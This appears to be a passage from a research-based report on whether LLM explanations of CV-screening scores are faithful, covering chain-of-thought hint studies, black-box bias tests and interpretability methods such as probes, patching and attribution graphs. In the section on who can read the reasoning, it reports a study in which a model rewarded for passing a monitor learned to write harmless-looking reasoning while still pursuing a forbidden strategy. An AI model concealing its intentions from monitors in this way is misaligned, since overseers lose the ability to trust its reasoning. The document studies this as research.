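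The results varied widely with the type of hint and with the method of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main method used a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. His alternative method first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgement.

| What the prompt added | Judge asks whether the reasoning relied on it | Keyword search first |
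|---|---|---|
| A claim that the model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest rate in one column and the second lowest in the other. Presumably the reasoning often mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as independently reached. A single figure can also mislead for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues, 59% in one by Chua and Evans, and 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the judge. Young attributes the gap between his results and those of Chen and colleagues partly to his hints, which were more explicit and so easier to mention.

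The first two rows are the relevant ones for a CV tool. A vendor that shows the model an applicant's previous score, or a recruiter's note saying "strong candidate", gives it the kind of hint that the model's written reasoning most often leaves out.

### What a missing hint proves

Tests with planted hints show only whether an explanation mentions one factor that researchers inserted. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise this objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. They argue that any short text about a huge computation has to leave things out, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete but still accurate about the part it covers.

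One study applied other tests to explanations that had failed the hint test. One test replaced the whole reasoning with three dots. The answer changed, which showed that the reasoning had mattered, in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% for one small Llama model. Another test sampled the same question many times. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it came close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. With hints in metadata or visual markings, extra samples hardly helped these small models.

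Their most informative test separates two paths by which a hint can reach the answer. Applied to the CV tool, let $x$ be a CV without the gap note and $x_h$ the same CV with it. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning that the model writes for each, and $p$ the probability of a failing score. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

averaged over many CVs. The indirect effect shows what happens when the vendor removes the gap note but keeps the reasoning that the model wrote with the note in view. If the CV still tends to fail, the note did its work through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions a gap. For the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero in all three small models and all three sets of questions. So the reasoning was more than decoration, although it concealed where its conclusion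 came from.

The experiments also have weaknesses. Most of the models were small, and the language model that checked explanations for mentions of the hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. The conclusions still held when the researchers kept only explanations that contained none of the hint's words.

The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is little help to a rejected applicant. If a career gap lowered the score but the explanation covers only project management, the applicant will try to fix the wrong thing in either case. The distinction is more useful to the vendor, who could generate twenty explanations for the same CV and look for factors that appear in only a few of them.

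### The case against, and its limits

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous where people rely on the text. They call an explanation faithful only if each step makes a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion really depends on the steps, and the text includes every critical cause. The steps must also be sound, which rules out cases such as a model miscalculating a side of a triangle as 16, then continuing with the correct value of 13 without comment. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents unfaithful reasoning on standard tests without planted hints. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones, but were not entirely faithful.

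Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that use chain-of-thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 out of 35 medical papers.

A model's written reasoning has proved useful for monitoring, because a monitor needs only some sign of bad intent to appear in it, and on hard problems the model may be unable to reach the answer without writing out the steps. The written reasoning is more likely to be faithful for a proof or a long calculation than for a CV score, which a model can produce in a single token with no reasoning.

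Barez and colleagues respond to the objection that recruiters rationalise their decisions too. They argue that people's accounts can be checked against other evidence, that training can teach a model to keep its objectives out of its text, and that it is legitimate to inspect a model's activations, whereas inspecting a person's brain in the same way would be unacceptable. The employer can't see any activations, so it benefits only from the first point, and only if someone does the checking.

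### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

A vendor wants to know about real influences, such as degrees and career gaps. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) designed a test for these that needs only black-box access. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 runs, it preferred the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, yet none of its explanations mentioned gender.

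The full method does this for every concept in the input. A second language model lists the concepts and writes versions of the text in which one of them is different or missing. The effect of a concept $C$ is the average distance between the model's answers to the edited text and to the original:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\big\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

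$\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the text with one of them in place, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across all concepts, between a concept's measured effect and the share of explanations that cite it as a reason. The score is high when the explanations cite the concepts with large effects and leave out those with small ones.

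One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which of them was incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. Much of the effect of wealth came from more cautious answers. When the text mentioned wealth, the model nearly always declined to choose and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. It often picked one of the men when their wealth was left out, even though the question was just as ambiguous.

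On 30 questions of this type, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and all three models are now old, so the method is now more useful than the scores. It also shows which reasons are missing from an explanation, which can matter more than the total score. GPT-3.5 had the best score, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's.

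### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

If an explanation gives the model's real criteria, a reader should be able to work out how it will treat the next case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea and obtained the best results so far for self-explanations. A model answers a question about, say, whether an employee with a given profile is likely to leave, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer for an employee who differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

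$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, and the score is 0.3.

The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11% and 37%. They helped least on moral dilemmas (6%) and most on diabetes diagnosis (43%). A perfect score wasn't possible because models don't always give the same answer twice. Qwen3-32B scored 36%, and Mayne and colleagues put its highest possible score at 78%.

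They also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, a small but consistent advantage that they take as evidence that models have some access to their own workings. The unrelated model's guess at sensible criteria still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the usefulness of these explanations does not come from self-knowledge.

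Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle that one should not actively intervene, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed. Across the income and breast cancer data, misleading explanations had more to do with relevant features such as education than with race, sex or age.

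All of these readers were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question. The study is small and the model old, but the result is worrying for employers, because a recruiter who reads a tool's reasons may become much more confident that they understand it without understanding it much better. Hong and Roth also found, using language models as readers, that reasons given after the answer helped about as much as reasoning written before it.

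### Asking for reasons that can be tested

A vendor can avoid part of the problem by asking the model for explanations in a checkable form. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three such forms, in which the model names the words that mattered, blacks them out, or rewrites the input to change the outcome. The vendor can test the last two immediately by feeding the edited text back in and seeing whether the answer changes.

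For the CV with 62 points, the vendor could ask the model for the smallest edit that would bring it to 70, then score the edited CV. If the new score is at least 70, the vendor has a working counterfactual after two requests, without a search program. The check doesn't rule out a smaller edit that would also work.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are much better at editing a text to change their own prediction. Each doubling in size went with a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of edits that worked, and the edits stayed close to the original text. Young found almost no relation between a model's size and whether it mentions hints, and Mayne and colleagues found a clear trend with size in only some model families. These results are compatible because identifying what would change an answer is a different skill from reporting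 what influenced it.

### Unequal explanations

Two applicants might get the same decision but different explanations, one careful and the other curt. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk, each in two versions that differed only in signals of gender, race, age or religion, such as the person's name. The prompt stated the decision and asked five models to justify it, so the models were explaining decisions they had not made. They also justified the opposite decision when asked, which shows that a fluent justification depends little on whether the decision is right.

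Veldanda compared the paired explanations on eight measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging and reading level, and reported significant disparities on all of them. The paired explanations differed in length by 30 words on average, with a gap of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The main result is weaker than it looks because the study tested whether the absolute difference between two explanations is greater than zero, and two texts written for different names will nearly always differ a little. To show that group membership matters, the study would also have needed to compare explanations for pairs of names from the same group, which it didn't do.

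Directional differences are better evidence, but there are few of them. Women received explanations about 17 words longer than men's, with more distinct reasons. Muslims received about 1.5 fewer reasons than Christians, in text with a slightly higher reading level. Only these four results were significant among 25 comparisons, of which about one would be significant by chance alone, and the religious comparison used only eight scenarios. Instructions to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well for everyone, did not significantly reduce differences in length, tone or reading level in the two models Veldanda tested them on.

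An employer could repeat the exercise on its own tool with black-box access, as long as it includes the same-group pairs.

### Who can read the reasoning

Most of these tests need the full reasoning text, which providers of closed models often withhold. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it did not show users the raw reasoning. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour. It said such monitoring would work only if it did not train the reasoning to look acceptable. It later offered summaries through its API. Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 but moved to summaries with the Claude 4 models that May, partly, it said, to prevent misuse. Google's API also offered summaries of Gemini's reasoning in 2025. Access to reasoning, like access to log-probabilities,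 changes from one model to the next.

OpenAI's monitoring argument has some experimental support. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues, who rewarded a model for reasoning that passed a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out the forbidden strategy. Similarly, a provider that polished its models' reasoning to read better for customers might well end up with text that reveals less.

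But a summary can leave out parts of the reasoning, and a customer who doesn't see the full reasoning can't tell what is missing. Young compared how often hint-related words appeared in the full reasoning and in the final answer that a user would read. The averages were about 87.5% and 28.6%. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, they were 93% and zero. The prompt asked the models to select one option, so brevity may account for part of the gap, and a provider's summary might retain more than a final answer does.

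With an open-weight reasoning model, the vendor can read everything the model writes before it gives a score. The vendor may not need to run the model itself, since Young collected his reasoning texts through a hosting firm's API. If it does run the model on its own machines, it can also edit the reasoning, replace it with dots, or combine one CV with the reasoning for another, and measure how the probability of each score changes. Even the full reasoning text can leave out something that affected the answer. In about three in ten cases where a hint had changed the answer, Young's judge found no acknowledgement of the hint anywhere in the reasoning.

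## Explanations built from weights and activations

If a career gap lowers a score without appearing in the model's written reasoning, its influence must still pass through the network's activations. A vendor with white-box access can record those activations, measure how the output depends on them, and overwrite them while the model runs.

### Gradients

Like LIME and SHAP, gradient methods try to identify which parts of the input mattered, but they do so without deleting anything. The vendor picks one output value $f$, such as the average score implied by the token probabilities. Each token enters the network as a vector. A single backward pass, the operation developers use in training, gives the derivative of $f$ with respect to every number in those vectors. The vendor then combines each token's derivatives into one figure.

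A gradient at a single point can mislead because it describes only very small changes. Take the three-segment CV that scored 62, and suppose its score followed the six effects in that example even when a segment was only partly present. The gradient for the gap note would be −5 in an empty CV and −18 in the full one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy in 2017 called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

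$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline might be the same CV with blank vectors in place of its words. Along the line from this baseline to the CV, the gradient for the gap note is $-5 - 13\alpha$, which averages to −11.5. The degree gets 11 and experience gets 12.5. These match the Shapley values only because the example assumes such a regular model. A real network is less regular between the baseline and the CV, so the two methods usually give different values.

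The vendor averages over perhaps 50 points, which takes 50 forward and backward passes regardless of how many segments the CV has. Nobody can do this calculation through a text API, because it accepts only whole tokens, not a vector 30% of the way from the baseline to a token, and it returns no derivatives. The in-between vectors are also a weakness, because they don't correspond to any possible text. The result also depends on the baseline. Because integrated gradients are complete and linear, the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to them as it does to SHAP.

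### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact about the input from the model's activations. Suppose the vendor wants to know whether the model distinguishes parental leave from other career gaps, even in CVs that don't give the reason. It asks a thousand past applicants about their gaps, runs their CVs through the model, and stores the activation vector $h$ from one layer. It then fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ on 800 of the CVs:

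$$P(\text{parental leave} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose one is trained on a single layer to predict whether a gap in a CV was parental leave, then tested on 200 other CVs in which half of the gaps were. If it classifies 85% of them correctly, that layer contains information about parental leave. A customer with only a text API can't train such a probe because they have no access to the activations.

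However, the model may not use this information when it scores. A probe could probably also tell British from American spelling, but few people would conclude that spelling affects the score. A probe shows that the activations correlate with a fact about the applicant. To show that the information affects the score, the vendor has to change the activations and observe what happens to the output.

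Activation patching is a common way to do this. The vendor takes the CV that scored 62 and replaces the gap note with a neutral line of equal length, so that the positions in the two texts match. Say this version scores 80. The vendor saves its activations, then runs the original CV again but overwrites the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones, and lets the model finish. The result is the share of the lost points that the patch restores:

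$$\text{share restored} = \frac{f_{\text{patched}} - f_{\text{gap}}}{f_{\text{no gap}} - f_{\text{gap}}}$$

If the patched run scores 76, the patch restored 14 of 18 points, or 78%, so most of the effect behind the gap passes through that location. An API user can choose the text but can't overwrite anything once the model starts processing it.

A 40-layer model processing a 1,000-token CV has 40,000 locations to test, and each needs a separate run. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution patching, an approximation that takes less compute because it uses gradients to estimate the effect at each location.

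Patching a whole vector changes everything the model stores in it. To test parental leave alone, the vendor can change only the part of the vector along the probe's direction $w$. If the score changes, the model uses some information encoded along that direction.

### Race and gender in CV screening

Karvonen and Marks (2025, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*) applied an edit of this kind to language models that screened CVs. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed nearly all racial and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks suspected those tests were too simple. They took 111 real CVs from information technology, changed only the candidates' names to signal race and gender, and asked each model whether to invite the candidate to an interview.

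Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed framework for fair hiring. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include: the name and location of the company (Meta, General Motors or Palantir), a description of its culture from its public careers page, and, in some versions, an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

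In the simple setting, the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models. When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Three closed models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These figures are averages over the four anti-bias instructions, but the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

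The bias always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender effects were generally smaller. Arcuschin and colleagues later found bias in the same directions in their hiring test. The bias remained about as large after the researchers removed what seemed a likely cause, the phrases praising diversity in Meta's description of its culture.

The gap disappeared when the closed models had to write brief reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also demanded the top 10%. If a vendor tests its tool with one prompt and then adds a sentence to that prompt at an employer's request, the tool could therefore be biased even though the earlier test showed it was fair.

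The written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. In the conditions with a statistically significant gap, neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found a justification that mentioned race or gender. The researchers also examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 CVs, changing only the demographic signal changed the decision, but the reasoning never acknowledged that signal.

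To edit the activations, Karvonen and Marks needed a direction for race and another for gender. They ran short synthetic texts from an earlier study through each open-weight model and averaged the activations separately for the two groups. Subtracting one average from the other and rescaling gave a direction $u_d$ of length one. They also computed $b_d$, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. During screening, they changed every activation vector $v$, at every token and in every layer, to

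$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\big(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\big)\,u_d$$

where $d$ stands for race and gender in turn, and $\langle v, u_d\rangle$ is the vector's position along the direction. If one group averages 3 along the race direction and the other −1, the midpoint is 1. The edit moves a vector at 2.6 to 1 and a vector at −0.4 to 1 as well, so later layers can't tell them apart along that direction.

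The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually to below 1. It also worked on CVs without names that indicated race. The researchers added a line to these CVs saying the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and region, but an edit using a race direction obtained from other texts removed most of the effect, which is good evidence that the models were responding to race.

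The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general ability, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8%. A cruder edit that set the component to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

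The study covers only two racial groups and two genders, most of its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and all of the models are now old. The models' age doesn't affect the study's main lesson about methods. Anyone with black-box access could have measured the gaps by swapping names and counting invitations. But the researchers needed access to the activations to show that an internal representation of race carried the effect, and to remove it, so they could do neither for GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

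Karvonen and Marks measured groups of CVs, but a vendor could also score a single rejected applicant's CV with and without the edit. The vendor would need to compare the change in score with the change from editing random directions, because any edit disturbs the model a little.

### Sparse autoencoders

Karvonen and Marks knew in advance what they were looking for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to reveal which concepts a model represents when researchers have no list of candidates.

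The obvious place to look would be single neurons, but many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. An SAE tries to undo the mixing. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a much longer list of features $a$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

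$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, a + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training on activations from a large amount of text adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises activating many features. For a CV, 60 of 65,000 features might be active at the words "left employer". A person or another language model labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The vendor can then switch a feature off and see whether the score changes. All of this requires access to the activations, and training the SAE requires them for millions or billions of tokens.

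Feature labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, where they could check every feature exactly, and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on examples alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as a sum ending in 5 when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expect the problem to be worse in fuzzier areas, which surely include judging job applicants.

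SAEs also lose information, because $\hat h$ never equals $h$ exactly and the missing part may matter to the score. Ameisen and colleagues list other known faults, including features that activate too weakly, general features that stay inactive when a more specific one is active, and poor results on classification and on steering, which means changing activations to push the output in a chosen direction. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports that SAEs often do poorly in causal tests. Its alternative, which looks for groups of neurons that activate together, steered three families of models better than SAEs did. It also beat a method based on the difference between two groups' averages, which is close to how Karvonen and Marks found their directions.

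*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the Google DeepMind team that publishes the largest open collection of SAEs has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. SAEs still have one advantage over probes, as they need no labelled examples. A vendor that already suspects that race or parental leave influences the output is probably better off with a probe and an edit. SAEs may be worth using to find possible influences, provided that someone tests each one by intervention.

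### A published attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features are active and how they influence one another on the way to an output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model is closed, but the researchers worked at Anthropic and had full access to it.

The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE. In each layer of a transformer, after the attention step, a block of neurons called an MLP processes the information at each position. An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point, while a transcoder imitates what the MLPs compute, using features that people can try to label. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Replacing the MLPs with it produces a replacement model, which only approximates the original. For each prompt, the researchers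 corrected the remaining error with error nodes, which nobody can interpret, and copied the attention patterns from the original without explaining them.

In this replacement model, the direct influence of one feature on another is simple to calculate. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) gives a formula that, with the indices for layer and position left out, amounts to

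$$a_{n \to n'} = \sum_{s} f_n^{\,s}\, J_s\, g_{n'}$$

Here $f_n^{\,s}$ is the vector that feature $n$ writes into layer $s$, and $g_{n'}$ is the pattern that activates feature $n'$. $J_s$ describes how a small change passes through the network from one to the other while attention and other nonlinear steps stay fixed. A full graph is too large to read, so software prunes it. That study kept the features responsible for 80% of the effect on the output and the connections responsible for 95%.

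One of the graphs by Lindsey and colleagues concerns a prompt about a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model has to choose one other symptom to ask about. It answers "visual disturbances", and its other likely answer is protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that is not named in the prompt.

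The graph begins with features for the facts in the prompt, such as pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache and blood pressure. These activate a group of features for pre-eclampsia. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure and then the other facts. The pre-eclampsia features then activate features for the symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis, and these features raise the probability of the answer. A weaker branch runs through features for the competing diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

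This describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in Claude itself. The features for pre-eclampsia's symptoms became less active, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder disorders. An unnamed diagnosis had affected the answer, much as unmentioned parental leave might affect a CV score.

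In another example, the model wrote "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so the model was using two routes at once, and an explanation that gave only one would be incomplete.

Lindsey and colleagues chose these graphs because they worked. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model computes. In a third medical example, the model's answer was to ask about chest pain. Features for heart failure and for a blocked coronary artery both supported that answer, but the graph didn't show whether the model used the question to decide between the two. Applicants would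 face the same difficulty if a graph connected their gap to a low score without showing what about the gap counted against them.

Intervention tests are also fairly coarse. Researchers usually suppress whole groups of features, and Ameisen and colleagues predicted the effects reasonably well a few layers later but much less well many layers later. A practised reader can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within one or two hours, but the tests take more time. An employer with 370 rejected applicants couldn't do this for each of them, though a vendor might do it for a disputed case or a pattern of complaints.

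Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards uses that could help safety work within 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps in their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than its predecessors, so the team wants monitoring methods that inspect activations directly.

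### Reading neurons directly

Researchers developed SAEs and transcoders because they had concluded that single neurons were uninterpretable. Several studies in 2026 questioned this conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description using MLP neurons needs no more active units than one using SAE features. They also built a gradient-based method that traces circuits through the neurons.

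*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He also thinks most functions that seem unrelated grew out of a single one. For instance, a neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one function.

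In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested another open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where the neuron fires from random text.

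Anthropic published related results in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" for both. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

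The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. With the error allowed to rise by the same 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. So even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a complete account of one score is too long for anyone to read, and software still has to select the neurons that mattered most.

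In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are practical for a vendor because they come with the weights, so the vendor doesn't have to train a dictionary of features first.

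### Two circuits for one score

Suppose two components of the network, A and B, both respond to a career gap, and the score falls if at least one of them is active. A researcher who switches off everything except A sees the score fall for CVs with a gap, and reports A as the circuit. Another researcher does the same with B and reports B. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour, so the researchers can't use this test to choose between them. Patching either component alone in the full model changes nothing, which might suggest that it is irrelevant.

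Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that non-identifiability helps explain why research on model internals produces so many false discoveries. A quantity is non-identifiable when the available data fit several of its values equally well. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the thousands of comparisons it made. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results from feature attribution, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses, which have produced plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and had learned nothing.

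They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. For example, a vendor could repeat its probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If the probe does just as well there, its result reflects the CVs rather than anything the model learned. In the example with A and B, switching off both at once would show that each backs up the other, but the number of combinations to test grows as fast as the number of edited CVs did for SHAP.

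Non-identifiability is a serious problem for the claim that a particular circuit is *the* mechanism behind a score. It is less of a problem for the finding that information about race affects interview decisions. Karvonen and Marks changed that information throughout the network and the decisions changed with it, so the finding doesn't depend on knowing which circuits carried the information.

### Tracing a score to training data

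All of these methods explain a score by the input or the computation. Influence functions, which explain it by the training data instead, estimate the effect of leaving out example $j$ as follows:

$$f(x) - f_{-j}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_j)$$

$\theta$ is the set of all the weights, $z_j$ is the training example, $L(z_j)$ is the model's error on it, and $N$ is the number of examples. $H$ describes how the average error curves as the weights change. An example has a large influence if learning from it moved the weights in a direction that strongly affects this applicant's score. $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, and researchers use approximations.

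The formula needs the example $z_j$ as well as the weights, so it can't be used on most open-weight models. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain that weights don't link back to the data that shaped them. They attribute major developers' secrecy about data to commercial and proprietary interests. Size is another obstacle. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, contains up to 15 trillion tokens and takes up 44 terabytes. Datasets also change over time, and earlier versions may disappear.

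A vendor that fine-tuned its model on, say, 5,000 of an employer's past decisions could rank them by their estimated influence on an applicant's score and look for a pattern, such as many rejected candidates with career gaps. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat, so the vendor could test the ranking by removing those decisions, training again and seeing whether the score changes. This still wouldn't reveal what the model had learned about career gaps during pre-training.

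### Tools, hardware and skill

Gradients, probes and patching work on any open-weight model that the vendor can load, and need only standard machine-learning software. Memory is the main constraint. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes, and processing long CVs requires more. Karvonen and Marks left out nine CVs of over 12,000 characters to save memory. A data scientist who has trained classifiers could probably learn to build a probe in a few days, although designing fair comparisons is harder than writing the code.

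SAEs and attribution graphs also need a trained dictionary of features for the exact model. Google's *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes free SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion weights. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) wrote *circuit-tracer*, a free program that computes an attribution graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user change features to test the graph.

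| Models that *circuit-tracer* supports | Sizes (number of weights) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion |
| Qwen3 | 600 million to 14 billion |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion |

The Gemma model with 2 billion weights runs on Google's free online graphics processors, which have 15 gigabytes of memory. People can also compute graphs on the website Neuronpedia without installing anything, though a vendor would need to think carefully before uploading an applicant's CV. Neuronpedia also provides ready-made versions of the J-lens, a 2026 tool that translates activations into words, for 36 models, the largest of which is a Llama with 70 billion weights.

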